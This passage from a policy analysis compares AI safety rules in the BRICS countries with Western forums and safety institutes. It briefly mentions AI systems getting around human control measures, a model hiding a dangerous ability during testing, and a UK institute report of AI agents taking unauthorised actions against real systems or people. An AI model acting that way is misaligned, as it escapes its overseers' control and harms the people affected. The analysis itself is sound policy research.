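BRICS leaders wrote in the opening lines of the Rio Statement that global AI governance must operate under "national regulatory frameworks". If the members had strict rules at home, the weakness of their joint texts would matter less.

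China has published the most detailed guidance on severe risks. Two bodies under its internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in it. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it advises developers to exclude sensitive material on these subjects from training data.

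To guard against loss of control, the drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These controls help only if the operators notice the problem in time and the system has not found a way around them. Still, the proposals go well beyond the general promise of human oversight that BRICS leaders made in Rio. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new focus on human control a "major leap" (quoted in China Daily, 2025).

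The framework is not binding. China's binding AI rules have mostly dealt with politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns. According to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, changes to the Cybersecurity Law that support AI and widen enforcement took effect on 1 January 2026, and regulators have clarified when operators of infrastructure in China must report incidents. Those duties concern networks and would not obviously cover a model that hid a dangerous ability during a test.

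The guidance could quickly become working rules. Within months, China had turned into rules some of the standards planned under the framework's first version, which covered the labelling of AI-generated content. But Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. They also find its answer to the dangers of open models unsatisfying. The drafters warn that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but propose only a more careful assessment of how flaws spread. A year later, Xi offered BRICS an open-source zone without mentioning this danger, although Beijing was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models.

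**India** has a safety institute, whose tasks under the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are to do research, draft standards and test AI systems for safety. The official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists loss of control as a risk and recommends mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. It also recommends a national system for reporting AI incidents, which the government would launch in the medium term.

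One of the seven principles in India's guidelines is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when all else is equal. The guidelines encourage voluntary measures to reduce risk and leave new laws for the long term. The Press Information Bureau's list of tasks for the safety institute does not include demanding access to a model or blocking its release. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which covers policy up to 15 August, still describes India's governance structure as evolving.

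India published the summary on 15 February 2026, a day before the AI Impact Summit opened. Its officials named loss of control in a national document in the same week that they hosted a summit whose declaration did not contain the word "risk". This is the best evidence that a government had thought about the danger and chosen to deal with it domestically.

**Brazil** had no AI law of its own when it led the drafting of the Rio Statement. Its Senate passed a bill unanimously in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by 21 August 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The law firm blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

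The Senate's text would set stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those for medical diagnosis and border control, and ban systems of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons, according to the company blog Brownpipe. The deputies may rewrite all of this, but if they change the bill substantially, it would have to go back to the Senate, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*.

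In the meantime, Brazilian regulators have made rules for their own sectors. The medical council's resolution, which was due to take effect on 26 August 2026, requires that doctors make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment and bars AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. Telecommunications companies must follow eight principles, including fairness and reliability. The data protection authority is supervising trials by three companies, one of which works on the security of AI agents. These measures could prevent harm, but they mostly bind the hospital or phone company that uses a model rather than the laboratory that trained it.

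Russia prioritises technological independence. Agonnoude and colleagues describe a national AI strategy that runs to 2030, a law protecting critical information infrastructure, and another that lets companies test new products under relaxed rules. The strategy favours domestic software and the use of AI in defence and security. Agonnoude and colleagues mention no duty to test models for dangerous abilities.

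According to the same researchers, South Africa is still building its AI rules. The African study rates its strategy as cautious in tone, with a medium emphasis on safety. Ramaphosa asked BRICS for more than his own government requires of developers.

| Country | Main rules or plans | What a developer of a capable model must do about severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| China | Safety framework; binding rules on content and cybersecurity | Nothing under the framework, which only advises |
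| India | Guidelines and a safety institute | Nothing binding; voluntary measures encouraged |
| Brazil | Bill awaiting a vote in August 2026; sector rules | No AI law in force |
| Russia | Strategy to 2030; infrastructure and trial laws | No known duty |
| South Africa | Policy framework in development | No binding duty to evaluate models |

Schwab and colleagues confirm part of this picture. Outside the European Union, they found no jurisdiction in their sample that places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The sample includes Brazil, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They examined official texts adopted up to 30 July 2026 and recorded missing rules as carefully as existing ones, but left out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret.

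The claim that members handle safety at home is true of China and India only in a weak sense, because officials there have studied severe risks and written advice about them. None of the five countries is known to require developers to test for those risks. Even if one did, its law would not protect it from a model released abroad, which is the usual reason for wanting an international rule.

### A wider meaning of safety

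*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a paper by African researchers, states the wider view most clearly. It defines AI safety as a field that deals with security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential harms. Under this definition, the Rio Statement's passages about lost jobs and neglected languages are also safety policy. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law qualifies too, because it requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people ask for a human to intervene.

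The wider view also covers harms that technical work can miss. Adams and colleagues found that about thirty countries had recently adopted AI safety and security frameworks, which mostly deal with making systems reliable and protecting them from attack. They also found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had used AI in ways that seriously threaten rights or the rule of law. More than half of those cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. A facial recognition system can pass every reliability test and still help a government track its critics, and few governments are likely to raise that use at a summit.

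But the African definition of safety includes existential harms. A forum that addresses bias but not loss of control has replaced one part of safety with another, so the broader definition cannot explain the omission.

If members simply cared more about everyday harms, they would presumably do more to prevent them. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out their AI frameworks in 45% of cases in developing countries, compared with 55% worldwide. BRICS has also not carried out the bias audits it promised.

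*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* offers a more ordinary reason for the choice of harms. Disinformation, privacy breaches and bias have victims whom voters can see, and they fit existing laws. Politicians may themselves be victims of faked videos. Concentrated power or a system that escapes control is harder to picture and to legislate against. This explanation would apply equally well to the French or US government.

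The need for access and the search for wording all members could accept explain most of what BRICS leaders wrote. They do not fully explain why the declarations left out catastrophic risks, which may simply be because nobody proposed including them. No leader is known to have asked the others to name such risks in a joint text until Ramaphosa did in September 2026. The response to his proposal will be better evidence of members' reasons than any past declaration. If they reject it openly, the record should show whether they fear exclusion, distrust one another or consider safety a national matter.

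### How different the Western forums are

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure the difference between Western and other approaches. They selected fifteen prominent international texts and institutions and gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on several principles. They then combined five of the scores:

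orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result means that a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one that it leans towards rights and safety.

| Text or institution | Score |
|---|---|
| Rio Statement | +2.0 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 |
| ASEAN guide | 0 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0 |
| Seoul summit | −0.5 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 |
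| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 |

All eight Western-led cases have negative scores, and none of the others does. The split is clear, but the formula exaggerates it. The formula has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that gave full weight to everything would score +1. It also subtracts safety from development, so a text that gives full weight to both gets the same total from them as a text that mentions neither, and a score of +2.0 does not mean that BRICS leaders ignored safety.

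Guey and colleagues' choice of cases also matters, because they included the Bletchley and Seoul summits but not the later ones in Paris and New Delhi, where Western and other governments were much less clearly divided.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China signed the Paris declaration, though it had not signed the one in Seoul, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined. France, the host, and India also signed. The American and British governments had nearly opposite reasons for refusing. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, whereas Britain wanted more on national security.

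The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has also put more weight on growth. Its Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct in 2023 for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". According to Schwab and colleagues, this was the first multilateral text to single out systems by capability, which BRICS leaders have never done. But in June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity", whose main focus would also suit a BRICS summit: helping small firms and governments adopt AI.

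Commitments made at Western forums are no more legally binding. The Hiroshima code is voluntary for companies. In Seoul, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and others voluntarily promised to keep the risks from their frontier models tolerable. National rules are mostly non-binding too. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, most of them rich, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

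Even so, the voluntary promises from Seoul have an advantage over the Rio Statement because they cover specific actions by particular companies. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework and is following it, but there is no equivalent way to check whether Brazil or Iran has addressed "long-term risks".

The larger difference is that several Western governments employ people to test models. Before the Bletchley summit, companies usually just briefed officials on their models' risks. At the summit, participating companies agreed to independent testing (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute. BRICS has no body that could have discovered what the institute reported in July 2026: nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people.

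Several governments have linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. None of its founding members belongs to BRICS, and Kenya is the only African country to take part. According to Sheehan and Singer, China has a growing number of organisations that evaluate AI safety. India has a safety institute. The Chinese and Indian bodies are national, so the other BRICS members have no right to their results.

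Western evaluators have limits too. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample, which includes Britain's, lacks the power to act on its findings. An institute that discovers a dangerous ability in a model may still have to rely on the company to delay the release.

Summit forums such as BRICS and the G7 cannot pass laws, so binding duties on frontier developers come from lawmakers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it places extra obligations on the developer. California's 2025 law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ and covers "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents".

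BRICS and the African Union emphasize sovereignty and equal access more than most Western-led forums do, but both groups of forums rely on voluntary texts. Expert testing is not exclusive to the West either, since Singapore and Japan both belong to the network of AI safety institutes. India could offer its own institute's methods and staff to other BRICS members without a treaty, which would give the group at least the beginnings of a shared evaluator.
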